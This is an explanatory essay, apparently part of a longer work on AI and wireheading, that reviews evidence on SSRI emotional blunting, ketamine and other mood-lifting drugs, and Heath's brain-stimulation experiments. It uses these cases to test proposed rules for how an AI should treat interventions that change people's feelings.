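Emotional blunting is a reduced range or strength of feeling, both good and bad. Patients describe themselves as flat, numb or detached, as Price, Cole and Goodwin reported in a 2009 interview study of the emotional side effects of SSRIs. Researchers now measure blunting with the Oxford questionnaire, which covers detachment, reduced positive feeling and general dampening, or with a single screening question. Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues (2024) used a single question in Japan for *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting in patients*.

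Estimates of how common blunting is depend a lot on who answers and how researchers ask. De las Cuevas reports that Goodwin and colleagues found it in nearly half of patients on antidepressants. A survey of 1,829 users put it at about 60 per cent, and a later one with 953 respondents at 71 per cent. People who are unhappy with their medication are probably keener to fill in surveys about it. *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses* collected open-ended descriptions of side effects from 1,283 patients and 40 health professionals. Only 11.6 per cent mentioned numbness, although this made it the most common addition to the researchers' own list. Some people who would tick a box for blunting evidently don't think of it unprompted, or don't mind it enough to mention it.

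In that study, a woman of 39 wrote that the drug "had removed my ability to feel sadness (or happiness)" without improving her depression, and that the flatness had lasted. A woman of 36 found the numbness "vexing in good times but beneficial in bad times" and thought it worth accepting. Someone who has cried every day all winter may be very glad to stop.

Others miss being able to cry. A patient in *What helps and what hinders antidepressant discontinuation?* used to be moved to tears easily but lost this completely on medication. In *It’s taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, a man called Arthur describes being happy in a new relationship and then, almost overnight, feeling nothing for his girlfriend. The researchers had sought out people whose sexual problems persisted after they stopped taking SSRIs, so his story shows how bad this can be but not how often it happens.

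De las Cuevas describes blunting as often welcome during the worst of an illness but burdensome to the same patient a year or two later, when there is little pain left to dull and the patient would like to enjoy a daughter's wedding.

### Does blunting come from the drug or the depression?

Depression also makes people feel less, and a reduced capacity for pleasure is one of its core symptoms. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, surveyed patients in the acute phase and in remission, and describe blunting as a common experience of depression, not just of treatment. Two of the three worked for Lundbeck, which sells antidepressants. Ma, Cai and Wang (2021), in *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder*, found no agreement about what causes blunting.

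The evidence that the drugs cause emotional blunting is nevertheless fairly strong. Blunting often appears after a patient starts treatment or raises the dose, and it may ease when the dose comes down. Some patients report it when their mood is no longer low, and say it feels different from depression. They may feel little pain or pleasure, while depressed people are usually still in pain.

Experiments on healthy people help separate the effects of antidepressants from those of depression. Langley and colleagues gave 32 volunteers 20 mg a day of escitalopram, a common SSRI, and 34 others a placebo, for at least three weeks. The volunteers then did two learning tasks. In one, they had to learn by trial and error which option was usually right, then adapt when the right option changed. On the usual measures, such as the number of errors, the groups did about equally well.

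The researchers fitted a model of how each person learned and found that reinforcement sensitivity, meaning how strongly past rewards and punishments steer a person's choices, was lower on escitalopram. The estimated difference was 2.77 units on the model's scale, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.40 to 5.29, so its size is very uncertain. In the second task, volunteers on escitalopram were also less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. They reported more difficulty reaching orgasm as well.

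None of this shows that the volunteers felt blunted. The researchers inferred a link between the learning results and what patients describe, and called a possible link to sexual pleasure speculative. Other studies agree only in part. In *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, a single dose also seemed to lower reinforcement sensitivity, but the statistical support was weaker. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) reports less learning from punishment and less activity in one brain region during reward trials. Its 64 volunteers probably overlap heavily with Langley's, so it adds little independent evidence. Langley and colleagues mention an experiment in which two weeks on an antidepressant strengthened the brain's reward-learning signals.

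Most likely, SSRIs cause some emotional blunting in some people, and surveys of patients also pick up a good deal of leftover depression. A doctor who mistakes blunting for leftover depression may raise the dose and make the blunting worse, while one who makes the opposite mistake may lower the dose and risk a relapse.

Moncrieff and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that antidepressants help by blunting emotions in general. Relief and numbness would then be the same effect, which patients would like or dislike depending on which feelings they had. De las Cuevas notes that researchers have done little to test this view directly against the idea that the drugs correct something specific to depression. The blunting view doesn't fit well with the case of the blogger with the mattress, who was moved by a song again after restarting Wellbutrin, but Wellbutrin works differently from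 an SSRI.

### What the route rule gets wrong

The route rule forbids every drug that Cipriani and colleagues studied, and how much patients would lose depends on who is right about the FDA trials. If Stone's model is correct, about one patient in seven would miss out on a large improvement, and nobody can yet reliably identify these patients in advance. If Meyerson's assumption holds, almost everyone with severe depression would miss out on a small one. An AI that obeyed the rule could still encourage all of them to see a therapist or go running.

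In return, patients would get protection from a danger that ordinary antidepressants hardly pose. The rats in the 1950s kept pressing the lever because pressing it felt good or at least made them want more. Langley's volunteers, by contrast, became less inclined to repeat something that had just rewarded them. Some drugs do cause euphoria, but an SSRI would be a poor way for a machine to fill people with bliss, since the typical complaint about SSRIs is too little feeling.

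Narrowing the rule to forbid only raising pleasure directly would permit SSRIs and still forbid the electrode, but it would leave people unprotected against numbness. Suppose an AI is meant to reduce distress, and one of its users has a boss who bullies him every day. On a drug that blunts him, he minds less, his distress score improves, and he stays in the job for another ten years. He feels no great pleasure, so he is not a wirehead in Niven's sense, but his score has similarly stopped reflecting how well his life is going. The blogger used the energy she got from her drug to get rid of the mattress, but both drugs act on the brain, so a rule about routes has to treat the two cases alike.

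The rule also gives no sensible answer to someone already taking an antidepressant. Imagine a woman who recovered two years ago, feels flat and asks an AI whether to reduce her dose. De las Cuevas suggests that such a patient and her doctor consider options including a lower dose, a different drug, psychological treatment or a planned stop. Lowering the dose acts on the brain systems that regulate her mood, as starting the drug did, and may bring on withdrawal symptoms. An AI that took the rule literally could not advise her either to lower the dose or to stay on it.

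## When is a mood-lifting drug a treatment and when an intoxicant?

If the route rule were narrowed to forbid only drugs that raise pleasure directly, it would allow SSRIs. But doctors have also treated depression with drugs that lift mood quickly or pleasantly, and some patients came to misuse them. These drugs test whether a rule against euphoria, an intense feeling of wellbeing, would correctly separate treatments from intoxicants.

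### Four drugs that lifted mood

American doctors began prescribing amphetamine for mild depression in the late 1930s. It works within about an hour, and people on it usually feel alert, confident and motivated. Dexamyl, a popular pill from 1950, combined it with a sedative to make users less jittery. Many users needed larger doses to get the same lift and felt wretched when it wore off. In 1971 the US government put amphetamine under its strictest controls for prescription drugs.

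Iproniazid began as a treatment for tuberculosis. In the early 1950s, doctors testing it at a hospital in New York noticed that very sick patients became cheerful and energetic, ate heartily and were sometimes hard to keep in bed. Recovering from a disease that might have killed them could have cheered them up, so their elation didn't prove that the drug acted on mood. But in 1957 the psychiatrist Nathan Kline and his colleagues reported that iproniazid also helped depressed people, and it became one of the first antidepressants. It left the American market in 1961 because it damaged some patients' livers, not because patients craved it.

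Amineptine, a French antidepressant from the late 1970s, mainly raises dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and reward. Some patients took far more than prescribed, and the manufacturer withdrew it in France in 1999. Tianeptine, another French drug, seemed milder. Researchers reported in 2014 that it activates opioid receptors, the sites in the brain where morphine acts. French patients typically take 37.5 mg a day, mostly without trouble. In the United States, where the FDA has never approved it, some people buy it at petrol stations, take dozens of times that dose and have withdrawal symptoms similar to those of heroin when they stop.

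### Is ketamine's high the treatment?

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors also give to depressed patients in much smaller doses, usually through a drip over 40 minutes. In 2019, American and European regulators approved a nasal spray of esketamine, one of the drug's two mirror-image forms. The infusion often causes dissociation, a feeling of detachment from one's body or surroundings. In CityNews' *Clinical trial patient says ketamine treatment for bipolar depression changed his life* (2026), Greg Rennie, a trial patient with bipolar depression, says he felt as if he were floating in outer space. He then saw himself in a dark room, which he took to be his depression. He rated his depression eight out of ten before the infusion and zero straight afterwards.

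The relief lasts longer than the high. A review covered in *Treating addiction with an addictive drug* (2026) found strong effects within four hours, a peak at 24 hours and some benefit after a week. The high might cause the relief, or it might be a side effect of whatever does. It might also help indirectly, if patients who feel it realize they have received the famous new drug and so expect to feel better.

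In *Randomized Trial of Ketamine Masked by Surgical Anesthesia in Depressed Patients*, Lii, Smith and colleagues (2023) gave 40 depressed adults either ketamine or salt water while they were under general anaesthetic for routine surgery, so that they would not experience the high. A day later, 60 per cent of the ketamine group and 50 per cent of the placebo group had improved by at least half on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, which clinicians use to rate depression.

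Bai (2023), reporting on the trial for Stanford, where the researchers worked, quotes them expressing surprise that patients who said their lives had changed turned out to be in the placebo group. Patients who had improved more were more likely to guess that they had received ketamine, whether or not they had. The researchers thought hope was the most likely explanation. They considered the surgery and anaesthetic less likely causes, since depression doesn't usually improve after an operation, but acknowledged that these could have confounded the result.

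The trial was too small to show that ketamine is only a placebo, though it is often taken to show this. Over the first three days, patients on ketamine scored an average of 5.8 points better than those on placebo, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13.3 points better to 1.6 points worse. A 5.8-point advantage would matter to many patients if it were real. The trial does show that people can improve a great deal without feeling anything during the infusion.

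Another Stanford team tried to block ketamine's antidepressant effect without blocking the high. In 2018 Williams and his colleagues gave patients ketamine twice, once after a placebo pill and once after naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. They had planned to study 30 people but stopped after 12 had completed both sessions. Seven of the 12 had responded to ketamine after the placebo, and naltrexone greatly reduced the benefit. It did not affect dissociation, so dissociation alone was apparently not enough to relieve depression.

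Ketamine's antidepressant effect may depend on the opioid system, which makes it harder to separate treatment from intoxication, because opioids are among the most addictive drugs. Boris Heifets, who worked on both Stanford studies, told Healio's *Ketamine’s antidepressant effect may require opioid system activation* (2018) that a link between the drug's therapeutic and rewarding properties should give pause to doctors who offer repeated infusions.

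But the study was very small, and it did not test naltrexone without ketamine. *Ketamine*, a review of the drug's two mirror-image forms, adds that naltrexone with ketamine may have worsened patients' ratings simply by making them feel ill. Heifets has also said that hope may work partly through opioid receptors. If so, naltrexone could have blocked a placebo response rather than ketamine's own effect.

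*Effect of naltrexone pretreatment on ketamine-induced glutamatergic activity and symptoms of depression* (Jelen, Lythgoe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 26 patients, in which naltrexone had a weaker effect. A day after ketamine, clinicians' ratings on the Montgomery-Åsberg depression scale had fallen by 14.7 points when patients took a placebo first and by 10.5 when they took naltrexone, so about 70 per cent of the improvement remained. Patients' own ratings showed no significant difference, and dissociation was again almost identical in the two conditions. The opioid system probably contributes to ketamine's effect, but the evidence that it is essential looks weaker than it did in 2018.

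Together these studies suggest that dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the benefit. Arvastson, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Antidepressant effect of ketamine unrelated to dissociation*, using a slow-release tablet that causes little dissociation, though most of them worked for a company developing it. A patient can dissociate and feel unhappy, or feel euphoric without dissociating, so a measure of dissociation doesn't show whether a patient is euphoric.

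### How much is left against a sedative?

Researchers can't anaesthetise every trial patient, so many compare ketamine with midazolam, a sedative that also makes people feel drugged. *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* (Jelovac, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which ketamine's effect size was 1.8 against salt water but 0.7 against midazolam.

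Their own trial, in a Dublin hospital, gave inpatients up to eight infusions of one drug or the other alongside ordinary care. Among the 62 patients they analysed, those on ketamine finished 3.2 points better on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients' own ratings showed no difference. Blinding failed, as the clinicians who did the scoring correctly identified about nine in ten of the patients on ketamine, so their hopes for the drug may have inflated even the 3.2-point difference. The trial also recruited fewer patients than planned, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

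A Canadian trial published in September 2026, which included Rennie, was more favourable to ketamine. According to MundoNow's *Ketamine Offers Hope Against Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression, New Study Finds* (2026), 68 people with bipolar depression received four infusions over two weeks. About 35 per cent on ketamine improved by at least half, against 12 per cent on midazolam, and the average difference was 7.3 points. Patients on ketamine dissociated more, so many of them may have guessed which drug they were on. *Comparative Efficacy and Safety of Ketamine Versus Midazolam for Suicidality* (2026) pools earlier trials and estimates ketamine's advantage at 6.2 points (interval 2.1 to 10.4).

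Ketamine probably has some effect of its own, but a much smaller one than the early trials suggested. Much of the rest of the improvement comes from patients' expectations. The truth rule would not let a doctor raise those expectations by giving salt water and calling it ketamine, but it would allow a doctor to be honestly hopeful.

### Where could the line go?

Speed of onset does not reliably separate treatments from intoxicants. Drugs that act quickly tend to be more habit-forming, but a rule permitting only slow ones would exclude ketamine. In an 80-patient trial covered in Healio's *Ketamine outperforms sedative for suicidal thoughts in major depression* (2017), ketamine reduced suicidal thoughts more than midazolam did within 24 hours. For someone who may not live through the week, that speed is the main reason to use it. The rule would also permit tianeptine, which takes weeks to relieve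 depression at the prescribed dose but which people take in large doses to get high.

Tolerance, the need for more of a drug to get the same effect, is a poor test of whether the drug is an intoxicant, because cancer patients often become tolerant to the morphine they take for pain. Craving is a better test, and would count against amphetamine and amineptine but not against iproniazid.

Ketamine is harder to classify. Jennifer Swainson, a psychiatrist who prescribes it, told CityNews that most people who take it for depression are not at high risk of addiction, and that many of her patients feel neutral about its effects or dislike them. But the actor Matthew Perry, who was receiving legitimate infusions for depression, also bought ketamine from a dealer and died of an overdose. Whether someone craves a drug depends on the dose and the person as well as the drug's chemistry, so a list of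 permitted drugs can't settle whether a particular use is treatment or intoxication.

One possible test is whether the benefit outlasts the drug. An amphetamine user's mood sinks as the dose wears off, while ketamine's relief lasts for days after the body has cleared most of the drug. But ketamine does badly if the benefit must outlast the whole course of treatment. In the Canadian trial, symptoms began to return about a week after the last infusion. *Integrating Psychiatric, Psychotherapeutic, and Nursing Care in Intranasal Esketamine for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) describes trials in which patients who had responded to esketamine relapsed less often if they continued it than if they stopped.

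Many ordinary medicines would fail this stricter test, including blood pressure tablets, because blood pressure rises again when people stop taking them. The test is also too lax, because an operation that left a man blissful for the rest of his life would pass it.

One test is whether the drug helps a person function, since a treated patient can often do his job and a drunk man can't. But amphetamine can pass this test in the short run, because it helps people work longer and concentrate on dull tasks, which is why armies gave it to soldiers in the Second World War. Someone could do excellent work on it for a year before sleeplessness and rising doses began to harm them. The test is also unfair to people whose functioning can't recover. A dying woman whose depression lifts for her last month has benefited, even if she never gets out of bed.

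The US approved esketamine on the condition that patients take it under medical observation, which makes it hard to take too much or to sell the spray. Supervision makes drugs safer, but it doesn't turn intoxicants into treatments. Doctors prescribed both amphetamine and amineptine, often to patients who were developing a habit, and an electrode in the pleasure centre would still be wireheading under medical supervision.

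### Would a rule against euphoria work?

A rule against any drug that causes euphoria would forbid too much. In the Dublin trial, mood rose more during ketamine infusions than during midazolam infusions, so the rule might well deny ketamine to a suicidal patient because of a pleasant half-hour she may not have wanted. It would also have stopped doctors from following up on what they saw in the tuberculosis wards. Like the narrowed route rule, it would not protect anyone from numbness.

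A rule against aiming at euphoria, which is close to the aim rule, handles ketamine better. A doctor who would happily switch to a version without the high isn't prescribing the drug for its high. Asking whether an AI would make the same kind of switch is useful too, but only if someone can check the answer.

The better test of the drugs themselves is whether they bring lasting benefit without craving. Iproniazid passes, setting aside its harm to the liver, and so does ketamine for patients who improve and don't come to want it for its own sake. The test counts against amphetamine for anyone whose doses keep climbing. "Lasting" has to include benefits that continue only while treatment does, or the test would rule out long-term esketamine and most other maintenance treatment.

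The test can't be applied in advance, because nobody knows at the first dose who will come to crave the drug. An AI using the test would have to start cautiously and watch for warning signs, such as a patient asking for infusions earlier than planned or hiding how much she takes.

It also leaves open what counts as a benefit. If a lower symptom score is enough, an implant that never switches off passes, because its owner is never without the stimulation and so doesn't crave it. The implant fails if the benefit has to be a better life, but only because someone has judged that the owner's life is no better.

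## What happened when psychiatrists stimulated the brain's reward areas?

No implant yet exists that keeps its owner blissful for life, but psychiatrists have put electrodes into the brain's reward areas since 1950, and some of their patients could press a button to stimulate themselves. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence about wireheading in humans, so they are a basic test of the route rule.

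### Rats at the lever

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, found that rats kept returning to the place where they had received a current to the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. The rats also repeatedly pressed a lever that switched on the current. With the electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger, rats might press several thousand times an hour for days. They would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and hungry rats often ignored food.

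How long rats kept pressing depended heavily on the position of the electrode. In one 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in regions above it slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

Olds soon called these sites pleasure centres. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, published by a society for research on eating and drinking, the public quickly came to see the discovery the same way. The idea had some support from a 1936 study in which Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains. Stimulation made the cats purr at only three sites, all in the area where Olds's rats later pressed the lever fastest. In *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958), Olds concluded that the cells responsible for reward run along the midline of the brain, separate from those responsible for punishment.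 But in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still an open question whether these effects had anything like pleasure in common.

### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. He did this to about 100 patients over three decades, according to Baumeister (2000), *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*. The first had schizophrenia, and Heath later treated many other conditions. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Doctors had little else to offer such people, because Heath started several years before the first psychiatric drugs (AANS Neurosurgeon, *In Review*).

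Heath's team drilled through the skull, guided the electrodes to their targets and left them there, at first for days and later for years. Some early patients had seizures, and some died of brain abscesses.

Heath reported dramatic effects. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes patients almost immobile with despair who smiled, talked and even giggled during stimulation, and whose symptoms returned when it stopped. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, a student essay that draws on a 1986 book about the brain, quotes a severely depressed woman who exclaimed, "You must be hitting some goody place." In HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, Heath says that stimulation stopped the rages of violent patients and the pain of people with cancer or arthritis. Most of this evidence comes from Heath himself. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, an early critic, accused him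 of working without controls and finding what he wanted to find.

Heath gave a handful of patients a button to stimulate their own brains. *Physical Control of the Mind*, a book by the brain-implant pioneer José Delgado that is available on HedWeb, describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, who used such a device for seventeen weeks. A counter showed that, of several points in his brain, he most often stimulated one in the septal region. He said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

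The same button gave this man a tantalising feeling and kept him awake, so we can't tell from the number of presses which effect he wanted. Heath himself concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 paper about two patients, that people will stimulate some brain regions at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath also once remarked that people press constantly for stimulation only when they are depressed, and lose interest when they feel well. Taylor infers that most people with such an implant would not become addicted to it. But Heath studied patients and had no healthy volunteers for comparison, so his remark is weak evidence about anyone else.

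### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19. He had epilepsy, a history of drug abuse, and repeated hospital stays for suicidal depression. He was also gay, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. When he agreed to take part, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana.

The researchers let B-19 have the button for limited periods. According to Heath's figures, he pressed it 1,200 times in one session, 1,500 in another and 900 in a third. The 1,500 presses came in a three-hour session, a rate of about one every seven seconds. He protested each time the researchers took the device away.

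Heath stimulated B-19's brain partly to change his desires. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report that the stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, and that they used these responses to start heterosexual behaviour. They showed B-19 a pornographic film of a man and a woman. Later Heath paid a 21-year-old prostitute to have sex with B-19 in a curtained room while wires still ran from his head. Heath claimed that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Later accounts dispute this, and the stimulation seems to have aroused him for a time without changing whom he was attracted to in the long run.

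Baumeister writes that for almost twenty years nearly all accounts of the Tulane research praised it, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls the B-19 study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy. It is also hard for a man in police custody to refuse a psychiatrist.

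Heath has had some defenders. His colleague John Goethe said that B-19 had approached Heath for help with his sexuality. Heath's biographer Lone Frank thinks critics judge him by the standards of a later time, according to History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim*. But even if B-19 did ask, he had been under pressure to do so for years, because the military had expelled him for being gay and his doctors regarded his desires as a symptom. Heath's treatment of other people does not inspire confidence either. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) reports that he tested LSD and bulbocapnine, a drug that can induce stupor, on Black prisoners without their knowledge.

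The route rule would have protected B-19 from the electrode, but it permits talk therapy, which therapists of the period also used to try to change gay men's desires. If talk therapy had succeeded with B-19, it would have spared him the surgery, but trying to rid him of those desires would still have been wrong, because they harmed nobody.

### A woman who could not leave the dial alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose implant had a much more ordinary purpose, to relieve chronic pain. She had been in pain for over a decade after an injury and had tried a number of drugs, according to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations, and she could adjust the current with a dial. Soon after the operation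 she noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks quotes the case report. The woman liked to keep the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and add short bursts at full power. The bursts never led to orgasm, and she had several episodes of disturbed heart rhythm. At the worst times she did this all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. The fingertip she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access to the device, but after a short break she always demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

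Portenoy and colleagues also found that the left side of her body weakened during stimulation and that her verbal abilities deteriorated. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Taylor notes that she had a history of addiction, and she is only one patient, so her case shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Wanting without liking

This woman doesn't seem to have enjoyed herself much, and neither does the narcoleptic man who felt impatient and anxious. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, offers an explanation that distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards it. The two usually occur together, so people rarely notice the difference, but he argues that they depend on different brain systems and that one can occur without the other. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette that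 he knows he won't enjoy.

Berridge used rats' facial expressions to tell whether they liked something. As BBC's *The science of addiction* explains, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and open their mouths and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Rats without dopamine stopped seeking out sugary food, but still licked their lips as usual when Berridge put it in their mouths. Rats with extra dopamine ate far more without showing any more signs of pleasure.

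In 1991, Berridge and Heath's critic Valenstein ran a similar test, using electrodes to stimulate rats in the lateral hypothalamus, the area Olds's rats had pressed so hard to stimulate. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal but did not lick their lips any more. If anything, they reacted to sugar as though it tasted bitter. Findings in people are comparable. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge is a poor predictor of how much they like the drug, but a better predictor of how much more of it they want.

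Berridge and a colleague then reread the reports on Heath's patients. They found that the claims of pleasure mostly came from the experimenters, with few quotations from the patients. B-19's electrode made him want to press the button and want sex more, whereas one might expect a source of bliss to take the place of sex. Heath himself noticed that B-19 didn't describe the feeling in words like "wonderful", and wondered whether his patient was just bad at expressing himself.

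Berridge's argument is persuasive for B-19 and Portenoy's patient, but not for every case. The woman who talked about a "goody place" presumably felt something nice. Other patients may have pressed for relief from pain or misery, which is worth having even if it isn't bliss. Berridge also accepts that some electrodes may produce real pleasure. His laboratory has found spots of about a cubic millimetre in rats' brains where opioid drugs can double the signs of liking for sugar, while dopamine has no such effect. A device aimed more precisely than Heath's might add the "gloss" of pleasure that Muehlhauser and Helm worried about.

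So there are two kinds of wirehead to guard against. One is content, as in Niven's stories, and the other can't stop pressing the button but gets little joy from it. The second is harder to recognise for an AI that learns what people value by watching what they choose, because it would infer from B-19's choices that the button was the best thing in his life.

### Electrodes as medicine

Modern deep brain stimulation (DBS) dates from the 1980s, when a French team led by the neurosurgeon Alim Louis Benabid began using it for chronic pain and the tremors of Parkinson's disease. It is now an established treatment for several movement disorders. A doctor usually sets the current, which then runs continuously from a battery under the skin, so most patients have no button to press.

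Electrodes implanted to help people move can also affect mood and desire. The New York Review of Books mentions thrifty patients who became compulsive gamblers and older ones with an overwhelming sex drive. Mind Hacks describes a man with Parkinson's who grew fond of switching his device off and on because it gave him a feeling like morphine. In 2003 Herzog and colleagues reported on a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common surgical target in Parkinson's disease. When the current first came on, she behaved as if in love with two of her neurologists and tried to kiss people. Later she bought clothes in binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed that her sons were plotting to get her money.

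Doctors can often find a better setting, but they may not always manage it. A man with Parkinson's might be bedridden when the current is off and manic when it is on. If he decided, while thinking clearly with the current off, that he would rather be manic and able to walk, the consent rule would let him have what he chose. The route rule would be harder to apply, because the electrode affects both his movement and his mood, and he wants it only for his movement.

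Surgeons treating depression have implanted electrodes in several brain areas, including the nucleus accumbens, a reward area. B-19's electrode was probably in or near it. Schlaepfer and colleagues reported in 2008 on depressed patients with electrodes there. The current gave them no feeling of pleasure, and they usually couldn't tell whether it was on. But one man, who said he noticed no change, remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its famous cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had loved 12 years earlier, before she became depressed.

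These patients seem to have wanted other things more, without wanting the current itself. This may be what some depressed people need, since evidence suggests many of them can still enjoy things like a sweet taste but have lost the drive to seek them out. Still, these are only anecdotes, and a visitor to Cologne may well think of the cathedral without brain stimulation.

Taylor wrote in 2012 that DBS had been very successful against depression, and cited patients whose feeling of emptiness vanished as soon as the current came on. Controlled trials have been less encouraging. The New York Review of Books describes the results of psychiatric studies as mixed, and Scientific American has covered at least two disappointing trials in depression. Researchers can test DBS by implanting electrodes in every patient and leaving the current off in some, so that both groups have the same operation and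 the same reasons for hope. If patients can't feel the current, this should hide which group they are in better than midazolam does in ketamine trials. As with ketamine, some of the early patients may have got better largely because they expected to.

### Would the route rule draw the line in the right place?

The route rule would have prevented the worst of these cases. It would have kept Heath from putting electrodes in B-19's head, and the woman who became addicted to her device would never have received it. An AI that always refused to recommend or control brain implants would avoid this kind of mistake.

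However, the rule is difficult to apply even here. Portenoy's patient had her electrode in a part of the brain that handles bodily sensation, and her doctors were trying to treat pain. If the rule bans only electrodes aimed at mood or reward systems, it would have allowed hers. If it bans any electrode that might affect mood or reward, it forbids DBS for Parkinson's disease, which has given many people back the use of their hands. Either version also forbids the stimulation after which a patient went bowling, because it might work.

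A better way to distinguish the cases is by how the patient used the electrode and what it did to the rest of their life. The narcoleptic man's septal button was a treatment when he pressed it to stay awake and something closer to wireheading when he pressed it for the feeling. Portenoy's patient had the same electrode when it first eased her pain and when she spent days doing nothing but turning the dial.

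The button probably matters too. Rats press less if the current arrives even a second after they press the lever, which suggests that compulsion depends partly on an immediate reward for each press. A continuous current set by a doctor gives no such reward. Leaving out the button is a simple safeguard, but it wouldn't settle every case. Suppose DBS lifts a man's depression, and a month later he asks his doctor to turn up the current to make him a little happier still. He wants more of the same current in the same place, so the route rule applies to his request just as it did to the original operation.

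Good intentions and signed consent don't settle the matter either. Heath believed he was treating B-19, who had agreed to it while in custody. The consent of Portenoy's patient was much more credible, and her doctors had a much better aim, but she still asked for limits on her access to the device and then demanded it back. An AI controlling the device would have had to decide which request to obey.

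## Does it matter whether a mind is changed by reasons, drugs or electricity?

Suppose Tom, the apprentice electrician, stops feeling worthless. The cause might be his thought records, an SSRI or an electrode. Many people would think better of the thought records than of the electrode, even if he ended up equally happy. The route rule and the reasons rule both depend on that intuition. Writers on neuroethics, the ethics of intervening in the brain, have argued for about twenty years over whether the intuition is right.

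### The case for a difference

Drugs and arguments both change the brain, so we can't distinguish them by saying that drugs change the brain and arguments change the mind. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, defend their own version of the distinction against the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, but accept his point that every intervention changes the brain. When Tom's therapist asks him about Dave, the sound of her question sets off activity in his brain, and any new thought he has is a change there too.

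Bublitz compares a person who watches psychedelic patterns on a large screen with one who swallows a drug that makes her see the same patterns. The light acts on the brain almost at once, while the drug first has to pass through the gut and the bloodstream. Since most people would still call the drug the direct method, "direct" can't just mean quick.

He suggests calling an intervention indirect if it reaches the brain through the senses, and direct if it gets there any other way, for example as a chemical or a current. CBT is indirect, while SSRIs and DBS are direct. He argues that this matters because people have more control over what comes in through their senses. Tom can doubt what his therapist says, change the subject or walk out, but he can't do anything comparable to a drug he has already swallowed.

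Bublitz and his colleague Reinhard Merkel think people have a right to mental self-determination, roughly a right to govern their own minds. In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz concludes that the law should ban direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and generally permit indirect ones, especially if they count as free speech. A woman who crushes an SSRI into her husband's tea because she is tired of his gloom wrongs him even if he cheers up, but she wouldn't wrong him by telling him he ought to see a doctor.

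Focquaert and Schermer put more weight on effort. An active treatment needs the patient to take part, while a passive one produces its effects by itself. Patients in CBT can think about each change as it happens and reject the ones they dislike. Drugs and electrical stimulation are more likely to change people abruptly or without their noticing. Focquaert and Schermer regard CBT as more active than drugs, and drugs as potentially more active than DBS.

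Bublitz offers some awkward cases. A film about refugees may change viewers' opinions on immigration with hardly any mental effort on their part. Someone on LSD may spend hours thinking about what the drug is doing to them. Doctors can turn DBS off in minutes, but nobody can undo a year of psychotherapy. In reply, Focquaert and Schermer agree that people can reflect on a drug's effects and stop taking it, and claim only that direct methods are more likely to interfere with such reflection. The Parkinson's patient who seemed to fall in love with two of her neurologists when her electrode came on shows how abrupt the change can be. Still, a greater risk of interference is a reason for caution but doesn't justify a ban.

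The President's Council on Bioethics (2003), which advised George W. Bush, raised a different worry in its report *Beyond Therapy*, that drugs would cut the link between how people feel and what they do and experience. People might see little reason to bother with work or children if a pill could supply the satisfaction they hope to get from them. The council compared such happiness to winning by cheating or being loved because of a lie, which rarely satisfies people for long.

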